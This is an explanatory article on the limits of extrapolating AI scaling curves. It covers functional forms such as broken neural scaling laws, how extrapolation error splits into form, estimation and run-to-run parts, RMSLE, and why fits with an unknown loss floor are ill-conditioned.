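# The limits of predicting how AI systems behave at larger scale

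## What it means to extrapolate a scaling curve

A scaling curve shows how a measured result of an AI system, such as its error rate or test score, changes with scale. Scale may mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size of the training dataset, or the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). To extrapolate the curve, researchers fit a formula to the results of existing training runs and use it to predict the result of a larger one.

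Extrapolating scaling curves is older than large language models. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) proposed a way to predict how well a classifier would suit a task, so that researchers could rule out poor candidates without training them on the whole dataset. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that error in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition fell along regular curves as datasets grew. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) then measured how language models' performance changed with parameters, data and compute, and found that some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

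Developers want such predictions mostly because large training runs take so much compute. If the data grow in step with the model, compute rises with the square of the parameter count. On that basis, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Developers need the whole curve for each design because the design that performs best at small scale often loses at large scale, as Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. Caballero and colleagues add a safety reason: forecasting new capabilities could matter a great deal for deploying advanced systems responsibly. Policymakers have a similar interest, since the rules they write today will apply to systems that nobody has trained yet.

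### Reading one curve

The vertical axis of a language model's scaling curve usually shows loss, the average error on the training objective, measured on text the model has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.

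Take an invented curve, with x as compute in multiples of the smallest run:

y = 2.0 + 1.0x^(−0.30)

The loss is 3.00 at x = 1, 2.50 at x = 10, and 2.25 at x = 100. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.00 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 per cent, and a loss of 2.25 means about 10.5 per cent.

The constant 2.0 is the floor, the value that loss approaches as scale grows without limit. Subtract it and the remainders are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25: every tenfold increase in compute halves what is left above the floor. This excess follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to scale raised to a fixed exponent, here −0.30. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

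log(y − 2.0) = log 1.0 − 0.30 log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −0.30. For that reason researchers plot scaling curves on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. The line is straight only after subtraction of the floor. The raw losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25, on the same axes, bend and flatten.

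When the exponent is small, reducing the loss takes a large increase in scale. Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that with exponent −α, halving the excess loss multiplies the required scale by 2^(1/α), which is about 10 for α = 0.30. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, using a formula without a floor, so halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. They also noted that performance has to flatten out before loss reaches zero, although their data showed no sign of it yet. Hestness and colleagues had earlier explained why they expected the power law to apply only between two extremes. With very little data, a model can do no better than its best guess, and with enough data, it reaches a level of error that more data can't reduce.

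People often want to predict not a model's loss but its performance on a downstream task, a test of ability such as arithmetic or question answering. The formula for loss does not determine the formula for a test score. Caballero and colleagues observe that downstream results are often harder to predict, and that some get worse with scale before they get better.

Every point on a curve also depends on chance. Each training run starts from a random seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different results. Strictly speaking, a scaling curve therefore describes an average over runs, but researchers can rarely afford more than one run at the largest scales.

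### Fitting, testing and predicting

Fitting a curve means choosing the constants in its formula so that it passes close to the results of completed runs. A close fit can be very weak evidence about larger scales. For example, the power law with a floor matches the three losses above to two decimal places, but so does a parabola in the logarithm of scale, y = 3.00 − 0.625u + 0.125u², where u is the base-10 logarithm of x.

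| Scale x | Power law with floor | Parabola in log x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 2.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.06 | 2.50 |

Hardly anyone would propose the parabola for a loss curve, because loss would then rise again at large scale. But the three points alone give no reason to prefer either formula, and people reject the parabola because of experience with other training runs.

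One more run at x = 1,000 would decide between them. Researchers test extrapolations this way by keeping their largest runs out of the fit and comparing them with predictions made from the smaller ones. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes such a test for a model of particle-physics data. The team fitted its formula to runs at ten compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^18 operations, and used it to predict the loss of five models trained with up to 113 times that compute. The predictions missed by 0.26 per cent on average and by 0.66 per cent at worst. The team trained the five models after the fit, so it could not have adjusted the formula to match their results.

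Held-out runs no longer provide an independent test once researchers use them to choose among formulas. To guard against this, Lourie and colleagues fit their formulas on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, check their choices on models of 67 to 134 million, and keep the 268-million-parameter models for a final test.

A prediction for a scale that nobody has run can't be checked against a result. A successful test at smaller scales supports extrapolating only about as far as the test did. Lourie and colleagues, with careful tuning, extrapolated successfully across about a factor of eight in parameters (roughly sixtyfold in compute, if data grow in proportion). When they repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out. Far from the data, the prediction depends mostly on the fitted floor, and estimates of the floor varied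 widely between samples.

More runs would narrow that spread, but they would not reveal a change that begins at a scale beyond the largest run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) warns that a fitted line can stay accurate over several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of high-quality data.

### The parts of extrapolation error

Extrapolation error is the gap between the predicted and the actual result at a scale larger than any in the fit. Four numbers at that scale are enough to take it apart. Let y be the result of the actual run and m the average result over many seeds. Let f̂ be the prediction from the fitted constants, and f* the prediction the same formula would give if researchers had unlimited runs inside the fitted range. Then

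y − f̂ = (y − m) + (m − f*) + (f* − f̂)

The term y − m is run-to-run variation, which comes from the random seed. The term m − f* is form error, which comes from using a formula that does not hold at the larger scale. The term f* − f̂ is estimation error, which comes from fitting the constants to few or noisy runs.

Suppose that the true curve is y = 2.0 + 1.0x^(−0.30), and that a researcher who does not know this fits a power law without a floor to runs at x = 1 and x = 10. Perfect measurements of 3.000 and 2.501 would give a prediction of 2.085 at x = 100. But the run at x = 10 happened to come out at 2.520, which raises the prediction to 2.117. The true average at x = 100 is 2.251, and the one large run comes out at 2.260. The total error is 0.143, of which 0.009 is run-to-run variation, 0.166 is form error and −0.032 is estimation error. The estimation error partly offset the form error.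 A single accurate prediction may therefore be partly due to errors that happened to cancel, which is a good reason to test on several large runs.

Nobody knows m or f* outside invented examples, but experiments can isolate one part of the error at a time. To expose form error, researchers fit rival formulas to the same low-compute runs and compare their errors on the same high-compute runs. *Skaling* (2026) does this with 112 held-out high-compute runs, on which its own formula had an average error of 0.60 per cent. The average error was 3.9 times as large for the widely used Chinchilla formula, which is the sum of a constant floor, a power-law term for parameters and a power-law term for data. Both formulas were fitted to the same training runs, so the difference in error comes from the formulas.

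Estimation error depends on both the number of runs and how well researchers tuned them. Lourie and colleagues varied how many training configurations (combinations of settings such as the learning rate) they tried at each model size. They saw no regular curve with 4 configurations per size, and the fit became accurate only with 256. Small models were far more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so careless tuning causes the most error at small sizes, where the fit gets most of its data.

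Run-to-run variation is easy to leave out of an error bar. A common way to gauge uncertainty is the bootstrap, which refits the formula to many resamples of the runs and measures how far the predictions spread. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this captures the spread of the fitted curve but not the spread of new results around it, so the interval is too narrow for forecasting an actual run. The omitted spread can be the larger part of the uncertainty. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which builds prediction intervals for benchmark scores, the width comes mainly from variation intrinsic to the scores rather than from estimation error. That variation includes more than differences between random seeds, since the data cover many different models. Caballero and colleagues find that results generally vary more between seeds when the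 horizontal axis is the number of parameters than when it is dataset size.

### Measuring the error

To compare predictions across tasks, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the units of the result. Caballero and colleagues use root mean squared log error (RMSLE). For each held-out run, take the logarithm of the actual result minus the logarithm of the predicted one. Square these differences, average them and take the square root:

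RMSLE = √[ (1/N) Σ (log yᵢ − log ŷᵢ)² ]

Here N is the number of held-out runs, yᵢ is the actual result of run i and ŷᵢ is the prediction for it. The measure depends on the ratio of prediction to result, so it penalises a prediction of double the actual result as much as a prediction of half. With natural logarithms, a small RMSLE can be read roughly as a percentage, so 0.02 means a typical miss of about 2 per cent. Caballero and colleagues list an RMSLE of 0.127 for a plain power law predicting the error rate of one image classifier that had ten labelled examples per category to learn from, which is a typical miss of about 13 per cent.

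RMSLE can make a forecast of loss look better than it is. On the earlier curve with a floor of 2.0, if the predictions for x = 100 and x = 10,000 are 2.20 and 2.10 and the actual losses are 2.25 and 2.06, the RMSLE is 0.021, which looks excellent. But the same predictions have an RMSLE of 0.39 when it is calculated on the excess above the floor, the only part that scale can reduce. The particle-physics forecasts should be read with the same caution, because their percentages refer to the whole loss.

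### Scale and calendar time

In all the curves so far, an experimenter controls the quantity on the horizontal axis. According to Zhao and Ren, when one resource varies along a curve, the others stay fixed or take their best values within a stated budget. Zhao adds that the architecture, data mixture, optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), tokenizer and evaluation must remain comparable across runs. Under those conditions, a difference between two points has a known cause, and anyone with the hardware can check the curve by adding a point.

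A chart of the best available result by release date looks much like a scaling curve, but it doesn't hold other factors constant. From year to year, developers spend more, buy better chips, improve their algorithms and change their data, and the tests may change too. The slope of the trend reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

A trend in loss over calendar time can bend even when the scaling curve stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that excess loss scales as compute to the power −0.30 and that compute grows fourfold every year. The excess loss then shrinks by about 34 per cent a year, a steady trend that a forecaster could extend with some confidence. If budgets tighten and compute only doubles each year, the excess shrinks by about 19 per cent a year. The exponent is still −0.30, and a prediction of loss at a given compute is as good as before, but the forecast for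 a given date is now too optimistic. To extend a calendar trend, a forecaster needs to estimate future spending, chip supply and research as well as the curve.

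## Functional forms and what a good fit shows

Before fitting a scaling curve, researchers choose a functional form, which is a formula with unknown constants. This choice limits the shapes the curve can take. For example, a formula that can only decrease as scale grows will never predict an increase, however many runs are used in the fit. In the formulas below, x is scale and y is a result for which lower is better, such as loss or error rate. Constants are positive unless stated otherwise.

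### Formulas that bend only one way

The pure power law has two constants:

y = bx^(−c)

Here b is the result at x = 1, and c sets how fast the result falls. Adding a floor a gives the form of the invented curve in the previous section:

y = a + bx^(−c)

The shifted power law has a fourth constant, d:

y = a + b(x + d)^(−c)

While x is much smaller than d, x + d barely changes, so y stays nearly flat. Once x is well above d, the curve behaves like an ordinary power law. Caballero and colleagues describe d as the scale at which results start to improve on random guessing, so the formula suits tasks on which small models perform at chance.

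None of these three formulas can reverse direction or have an inflection point. The slope of the shifted power law is −bc(x + d)^(−c−1), which is negative at every scale. The slope's rate of change is bc(c + 1)(x + d)^(−c−2), which is always positive. Setting d to zero gives the same signs for the other two formulas, and the floor is a constant, so it doesn't affect the slope. All three curves therefore fall at every scale, and each further unit of scale lowers y by less than the one before. Logarithmic axes can hide this, because on them a shifted power law with a floor runs flat, then steep, then flat again, which looks like a slow start followed by a breakthrough.

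Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, proposed a formula that does allow an inflection point:

(y − a) / (r − y)^g = bx^(−c)

The constant r is the result of random guessing, and g is an extra exponent. With g = 0 the formula is the power law with a floor again. Caballero and colleagues give an example with a = 0.25, r = 0.75, b = g = 1 and c = 2, which can be solved for y:

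y = 0.25 + 0.5 / (1 + x²)

If y is an error rate, it starts at 75 per cent, the rate for guessing among four answers, and ends near 25 per cent. It falls slowly at first, fastest at the inflection point (about x = 0.58, where y is 62.5 per cent), and slowly again after that. The formula still can't produce a curve that falls and then rises, because it gives exactly one x for every y, and such a curve would pass through some values of y twice.

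Some real curves reverse direction. In double descent, test results improve with scale, get worse for a while, and then improve again. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes tasks with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, and tasks where results get worse before they recover. It calls this diversity a major obstacle to extrapolation. Fitting any of the four formulas above rules out all such behaviour in advance.

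### The broken neural scaling law

Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken neural scaling law (BNSL) to cover these shapes. It joins several power laws end to end, with a break between each and the next:

y = a + bx^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The symbol ∏ᵢ means that the brackets for all the breaks, numbered from 1 to n, are multiplied together.

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
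| n | number of breaks |
| a | floor, the limit of y as scale grows |
| b | height of the first segment |
| c₀ | exponent of the first segment; zero if the curve starts flat at random guessing |
| cᵢ | change in the exponent at break i; may be negative |
| dᵢ | scale at which break i takes place |
| fᵢ | width of break i; the smaller it is, the sharper the break |

Each bracket produces one break. When x is far below dᵢ, the ratio x/dᵢ raised to the power 1/fᵢ is close to zero, so the whole bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above dᵢ, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible and the bracket is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the exponent. The constant fᵢ only affects the transition between the two. The slope on logarithmic axes goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its total change over an 81^fᵢ-fold range of scale, which is 81-fold for fᵢ = 1 and 1.6-fold for fᵢ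 = 0.1.

The simpler formulas are special cases of BNSL, which reduces to the power law with a floor when it has no breaks and to the shifted power law when it has one break, c₀ = 0 and f = 1. Lowering f below 1 while keeping c₀ = 0 gives the curve an inflection point, which the shifted power law can't have. The example from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' formula is also exactly a one-break BNSL, with b = 0.5, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 2, d₁ = 1 and f₁ = 0.5.

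A negative cᵢ can turn the curve upward. Suppose there is no floor, b = 1, c₀ = 0.3, and the curve has sharp breaks at x = 10 (c₁ = −0.5) and x = 100 (c₂ = 0.5). Ignoring the slight rounding at the breaks, y falls from 1.00 at x = 1 to 0.50 at x = 10, rises to 0.79 at x = 100, and falls again to 0.40 at x = 1,000. This pattern, called double descent, requires two breaks. Caballero and colleagues fitted such a curve to published results for transformers (the network design behind most language models) trained to translate text. They measured scale by model width, and both breaks lay inside the fitted data. The fit therefore tested only whether the formula could continue a curve that had already turned twice, since it did not have to predict either turn.

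### How well BNSL extrapolates

According to Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, earlier work had mostly reported the best-fitting constants and had rarely checked predictions beyond the data. They released a benchmark for such checks, and Caballero and colleagues used it to compare BNSL with the four other formulas. The benchmark has 72 vision tasks, one for each combination of six image models, four small datasets and three numbers of labelled examples per category (5, 10 or 25). Each task measures the model's error rate on the dataset after it has been pretrained on subsets of a larger image collection and given the labelled examples. Scale is the amount of pretraining data. The 20 language tasks consist of ten results from BIG-Bench (a collection of tests for language models), five language-modelling losses and five translation losses. For every task, Caballero and colleagues compared the formulas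 by their RMSLE on runs larger than any used in the fit.

| Formula | Best on vision tasks | Best on language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 2.78% | 10% |
| Power law with floor | 4.17% | 5% |
| Shifted power law | 9.72% | 10% |
| Formula with guessing level r | 13.89% | 0% |
| BNSL | 69.44% | 75% |

BNSL came first on 50 of the 72 vision tasks and 15 of the 20 language tasks. Some of the margins were large. For the image classifier on which the pure power law had an RMSLE of 0.127, BNSL had 0.0067 and the next best formula 0.031. Other wins made almost no practical difference. For the language-modelling losses, a power law with a floor already predicted all five curves to within about 0.17 per cent. One weakness in the comparison's design is that Caballero and colleagues took the errors of the four older formulas from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, so some of the gap may come from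 different fitting procedures.

BNSL did worst on Caltech101, a dataset of images in 101 categories, where it lost 9 of the 18 tasks and tied one. In one of the losses, with 25 labelled examples per category, its RMSLE was 0.193, compared with 0.083 for the pure power law. BNSL contains the pure power law as a special case, so it could have produced the same prediction. The fitting procedure produced different constants because they matched the smaller runs better, and the extra flexibility made the forecast worse. BNSL also did much worse than the shifted power law on a BIG-Bench unit-conversion task, with an RMSLE of 0.0107 compared with 0.0015.

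Caballero and colleagues attribute the failures on Caltech101 and BIG-Bench to fits whose largest run lay near or before a break. They add that with so few points, the fitting software could not tell a real break from noise. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by inspecting the plots once the results were known. A forecaster with only the smaller runs would not know which of the 72 tasks would fail this way.

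The forecaster must also choose how many breaks to use. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few of the runs available for fitting. They fit BNSL to the rest with different values of n and keep the n that best predicts the held-out runs. They use the same method to decide whether to discard the smallest runs, which can help when an early sharp break has little to do with the later curve. Neither choice uses the final test runs, so the test remains fair. But the method can only detect breaks that affect the available runs. If the next break begins beyond them, a fit that omits it will predict the held-out runs just as well.

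### Formulas with several inputs

BNSL describes what happens as one quantity grows, while developers usually change several at once. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended it to any number of inputs, such as parameters, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. With two inputs and one break, the basic component is

K = b x₁^(−c₁) x₂^(−c₂) × [1 + (x₁^(g₁) x₂^(g₂) / d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

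The exponents g₁ and g₂ correspond to the change in exponent in BNSL. The break occurs where x₁^(g₁) x₂^(g₂) equals d, so more data can change the model size at which it occurs. The total, R, is the sum of this component and a separate term for each input, which dominates when that input is the bottleneck.

The next step keeps results within their possible range. Replacing R with (1/R + 1/r)^(−1) leaves small values almost unchanged and holds large ones below r. With r = 0.75, an R of 0.1 becomes 0.09, and an R of 10 becomes 0.70. To this the formula adds terms for settings that do harm when they are too large, such as the learning rate. Call the result Q. The complete unified neural scaling law (UNSL) is

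y = a₀ + {[Q + (Q′ + 1/a₁)^(−1)]^(−1) + 1/a₂}^(−1)

Here a₀ is the floor and a₂ is the worst value the measure allows, so 1/a₂ is zero for a measure without an upper limit. Q′ has the same structure as Q but its own constants. It appears as a reciprocal, so the term containing it grows as Q′ shrinks, up to the limit a₁. That term represents overfitting, where a model trained repeatedly on the same data gets worse on new data.

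UNSL gave the best extrapolations on 14 of 23 vision tasks (60.87 per cent) and 8 of 9 language tasks (88.89 per cent). Its closest rivals were three versions of itself with some of the structure removed. The team proves that, with enough breaks, all four versions can approximate any continuous positive curve over a limited range as closely as one likes. They still extrapolated differently because of the structure the team had built into the formula. On the language task where three inputs varied, UNSL had an RMSLE of 0.0078, while the simpler versions had between 0.0149 and 0.0200.

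*Skaling* changes much less. It starts from the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. Because the formula adds a term for size to a term for data, the gain from more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. The *Skaling* team estimated from real runs how the gain from data changes with model size and found that larger models gain more. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

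L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. If both terms equal 1 and k = 0.5, halving one term lowers the loss by 0.19, and halving both lowers it by 0.41, more than twice as much. With k = 1, the reductions would be 0.5 and 1.0. On the team's two main sets of runs, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

This formula had an average error of 0.60 per cent on the 112 held-out runs, against 2.34 per cent for the Chinchilla formula. The held-out runs were the eight that used the most compute at each of 14 ratios of tokens to parameters. The team fitted all the formulas with the same software, which removes one source of doubt present in the BNSL comparison. A rival with nine constants, the Farseer law, had an error of 0.80 per cent, so extra constants alone don't explain the improvement, though the team admits that the Farseer law may also be harder to fit. Near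 the best ratios of tokens to parameters, a simple power law fitted separately at each ratio did slightly better than the new formula, with an error of 0.77 per cent against 0.88 per cent.

The new formula's advantage also depends on the data. On a set of code-trained models and on the original Chinchilla runs, k came out between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two formulas performed about equally well. On seven runs far outside the range of one of the main datasets in size and data, the errors were 2.31 per cent for the new formula and 2.46 per cent for Chinchilla, a gap within the variation between repeated fits. On three similarly distant runs from the team's other dataset, the new formula's error was 0.70 per cent and Chinchilla's was 5.17 per cent.

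### From a good fit to the right formula

Caballero and colleagues think it relatively likely that variants of smoothly broken power laws are the "true" form of many, perhaps all, neural network scaling curves. The argument for such a claim is that the formula fits the runs and also predicted larger runs that the researchers had kept out of the fit, so it is the right formula and will hold at any scale.

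A close fit means little by itself. Caballero and colleagues concede that BNSL with enough segments can fit any smooth curve, since many short, nearly straight pieces can follow any smooth line. Each break adds three constants, so a formula with many breaks would fit whether or not it reflected how networks learn. They reply that a whole scaling curve often needs only a few breaks. This is a good answer when there are many data points, because a formula with six constants could easily fail to fit dozens of them, but it is weaker when there are few. In their tests on GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, they had eight model sizes, fitted seven and predicted the largest. A BNSL with one break has six constants, so seven points hardly test the fit. They also chose to show tasks on which seven points were enough, and they note that many other tasks would need considerably more.

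Even a formula with few constants and plenty of data can fit well and then predict poorly outside the fitted range. On the *Skaling* team's own runs, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in loss within the fitted range. Its average error was 0.81 per cent within that range but rose to 5.17 per cent well outside it. The errors within the range were small but followed a pattern that an overall measure of fit does not show. They grew towards the edges, and the predictions were too high at some edges and too low at others.

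Predicting held-out runs is much better evidence than a good fit, because the formula could have failed. How much better depends on how hard those runs were to predict. Most of the BNSL plots show the region around a single break, and in many of them the bend has already begun in the fitted data. Such a test shows that the formula can predict the rest of a bend, which is useful and which a power law with a floor often can't do. It doesn't show that the formula can predict a bend before it begins. In the experiment on four-digit addition, the prediction worked only once the fit included runs from beyond the break.

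Caballero and colleagues report a much longer extrapolation, accurate at more than 100,000 times the largest fitted scale. They fitted BNSL to smaller training runs from OpenAI's report on its language model GPT-4 and tested it on a single run, GPT-4 itself. The measure is bits per word on OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data. They call this downstream performance, but it is a loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, and not a score for completing programming tasks. They give no rival formula's error on this run, and the plain power law with a floor was already accurate on the benchmark's language-modelling losses, as noted above. The result is therefore good evidence that one loss curve stayed smooth over five orders of magnitude of compute. It gives little reason to prefer BNSL to simpler formulas, and none to expect equally long extrapolations to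 work for a test score with a sharp break. The five forecasts in *Predict before you train* cover a much shorter distance but test the formula on more than one run.

Successful predictions don't show that a formula is right, because incompatible formulas can pass the same test. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to 221 of the original Chinchilla runs, on models of up to 4 billion parameters, and compared their predictions for larger models. A power law had an average error of 1.34 per cent. A log-quadratic surface did better, at 0.79 per cent, even though it can't hold at every scale. It is a version, with several inputs, of the parabola that fitted three losses in the previous section, and like that parabola it must eventually turn upward or fall without limit.

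Studies also differ on which formula predicts best. *Practical Scaling Laws* proposes another form, in addition to UNSL and the *Skaling* formula, and refits it to five published sets of runs, each chosen for a different training regime. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that its formula beats two other 2026 proposals at predicting runs that use more compute. These papers study somewhat different problems, so their results don't contradict one another. But several formulas can't all be the true one, and a win in the inventors' own comparison shows only that a formula predicts better than the rivals they chose, at the extrapolation distance they tested.

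Differences in the fitted constants also matter, even where the curves nearly coincide. On the larger of the two main datasets, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss floor of 0.45 and the *Skaling* formula gives 0.03. None of the runs come close to the floor, so a lower floor combined with a slower decline can produce almost the same losses within the data. The *Skaling* team does not take its low value to mean that loss can fall almost to zero. The choice of formula would still affect a developer's decisions. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the Chinchilla formula gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the *Skaling* formula and estimates made without either formula give 20 to 40.

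A researcher may not need the right formula. To plan a run ten times larger than the last, a formula only needs a good record in held-out tests over a factor of ten. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see next, takes this approach. It fitted several formulas, including one-break versions of BNSL and UNSL, to 47 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) from models with up to 2 billion parameters, then compared the formulas' errors on 33 checkpoints from models with 4 and 8 billion. Evidence of this kind can also rule out formulas. The *Skaling* team found that the gain from data depends on model size, so no formula that simply adds a size term to a data term could be exactly right for those runs, however well it fitted.

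Even if everyone agreed that BNSL was the true form, the last step, from having the right formula to predicting every scale, would not follow. BNSL is a family of curves, and training runs determine a break's constants only if the break measurably affects their results. Compare y = x^(−0.3) with the same curve multiplied by [1 + (x/10,000)^10]^(−0.05), which adds a sharp break at x = 10,000. Both are BNSLs. Up to x = 1,000 they differ by less than one part in a billion, far less than the variation between seeds, but at x = 1,000,000 they differ by a factor of ten. The observation that few breaks suffice doesn't rule out the extra break, because researchers counted breaks only within the range of their data. To rule it out, they would need runs closer to the break or a reason, independent of the fit, to think that the curve stays smooth.

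## How estimation error grows with distance from the data

Suppose the chosen formula is right at every scale, so form error is zero. A prediction can still miss because the formula's constants come from a limited number of noisy runs. This estimation error grows as the target moves further from the data, at a rate that depends mostly on which constants the runs have to determine.

### A straight line with a known floor

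The easiest case is a power law whose floor researchers already know. They subtract the floor from each loss and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the excess by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The standard error of the line, the typical size of its estimation error, is then

SE = s √[1/n + (u* − ū)² / S_uu]

Here n is the number of runs, s is the scatter of single runs around the line, and u is the base-10 logarithm of scale. The target is at u*, the average over the runs is ū, and S_uu is the sum of the runs' squared distances from ū. The first term under the root comes from error in the height of the line and is the same at every scale. The second comes from error in the slope and grows with the target's distance from ū.

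If the floor is known, estimation error stays fairly small even in very long extrapolations. Suppose five runs between 10^18 and 10^20 operations are spaced half a power of ten apart, and their excess losses scatter by 2 per cent. Then ū is 19 and S_uu is 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5. At 10^21 operations the standard error is 0.02 × √(0.2 + 4/2.5), or about 2.7 per cent of the excess loss. At 10^24, which is 10,000 times the largest run, it is 0.02 × √(0.2 + 25/2.5), or about 6.4 per cent. A prediction interval for one new run must also allow for that run's own scatter.

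The same calculation shows which runs matter most. Lourie and colleagues explain that the predicted logarithm is a weighted sum of the measured ones, in which run i has weight 1/n + (u* − ū)(uᵢ − ū)/S_uu. For the prediction at 10^24, the weights from the smallest run to the largest are −1.8, −0.8, 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2. Their squares add up to 10.2, the number under the root above. If all five excess losses are 5 per cent too high, the prediction is 5 per cent too high, because the weights add up to 1. If only the smallest run's excess loss is 5 per cent too high, the line becomes too steep and the prediction drops by about 8 per cent.

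### An unknown floor

In practice researchers have to estimate the floor from the same runs as everything else. The two curves below have different floors and exponents.

| Scale x | y = 2.0 + 1.0x^(−0.30) | y = 1.9 + 1.1x^(−0.248) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.0% |
| 10 | 2.501 | 2.521 | +0.8% |
| 100 | 2.251 | 2.251 | 0.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.063 | 2.012 | −2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.016 | 1.936 | −4.0% |

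Between x = 1 and x = 100 the curves never differ by more than about 0.8 per cent. At x = 1,000,000 they differ by 4 per cent. The differences are much larger in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The first curve reaches a loss of 2.05 at about x = 22,000 and the second at about x = 3,100, so the first requires about seven times as much compute. The second curve reaches a loss of 1.95 at about x = 260,000, and the first never reaches it.

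The effects of a lower floor and a slower decline nearly cancel within the range of the data, as they did for the two floors fitted to the *Skaling* runs. So runs in that range give a much better estimate of a combination of the two than of either alone. Statisticians call such a fit ill-conditioned, meaning small changes in the data cause large changes in the fitted constants.

Three runs are enough to show this. On the first curve, the loss falls by 0.499 from x = 1 to x = 10 and by 0.250 from x = 10 to x = 100. The floor cancels out of both differences, and their ratio, 0.501, is 10^(−0.30), so the exponent is 0.30. If the middle run comes out 1 per cent too high, at 2.526, the differences become 0.474 and 0.275, and the estimated exponent drops to 0.24 and the estimated floor to 1.87. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* warns that fitting several power laws to a narrow range of small runs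 can turn noise into severe extrapolation errors, and it uses differences of this kind to find stable starting values for a fit. Taking differences makes the calculation more stable, but it adds no information about the floor beyond what the runs contain.

Fitting the floor as a free parameter has a large effect on the five-run example. The table gives approximate standard errors, as a percentage of the excess loss, if those runs follow the first curve with x = 1 at 10^18 operations.

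| Target compute | Floor known | Floor fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 10^21 | 2.7% | 12% |
| 10^22 | 3.9% | 39% |
| 10^24 | 6.4% | 230% |

At the largest fitted scale, not knowing the floor hardly matters. At 10^24, it makes the standard error about 36 times as large. That error is still under 2 per cent of the total loss, but it is too large for the prediction to give a useful estimate of the excess over the floor.

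Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern in their repeated fits to real runs and conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten. They also point out that comparing two models by extrapolating far enough amounts to comparing their estimated floors.

For example, Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The original design places them after each block's main computation (post-norm), and current practice is to place them before it (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models of 4 and 34 million parameters, once with a separate floor for each design and once with a shared floor, and tested the curves on models of 134 million. Both versions predicted the test runs about equally well. They then refitted the curves to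 all three sizes. Pre-norm was better throughout the tested range. Beyond that range, the curves with separate floors predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, while those with a shared floor predicted that it never would.

It is reasonable to fit both designs with the same floor, because they learn from the same text and its unpredictability limits any model. But a fitted floor may also reflect limits of the design or its tuning, which could differ. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm, partly because it scaled better where they had data and partly because post-norm was harder to tune throughout. They already knew that the field had settled on pre-norm, so the agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that assuming a shared floor would identify the better design in a new case.

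### Nearly equal fits

Researchers usually fit the Chinchilla formula by starting an optimizer from many initial guesses, improving each one step by step, and reporting only the best-fitting set of constants found. For four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. From these, they chose the constants with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. For the same target loss, these extremes differed in required compute by a factor of 14 on one set of runs and by up to 146 on another.

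Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, because the standard procedure had stopped between 2 and 180 per cent above the smallest possible misfit. Better software would not remove the rest. On a set of artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the smallest possible misfit but gave compute figures that differed by a factor of 74.6. In a least-squares fit to 100 runs, moving one constant by one standard error and readjusting the others raises the misfit by about 1 per cent, so a difference that small is no reason to prefer one fit to the other.

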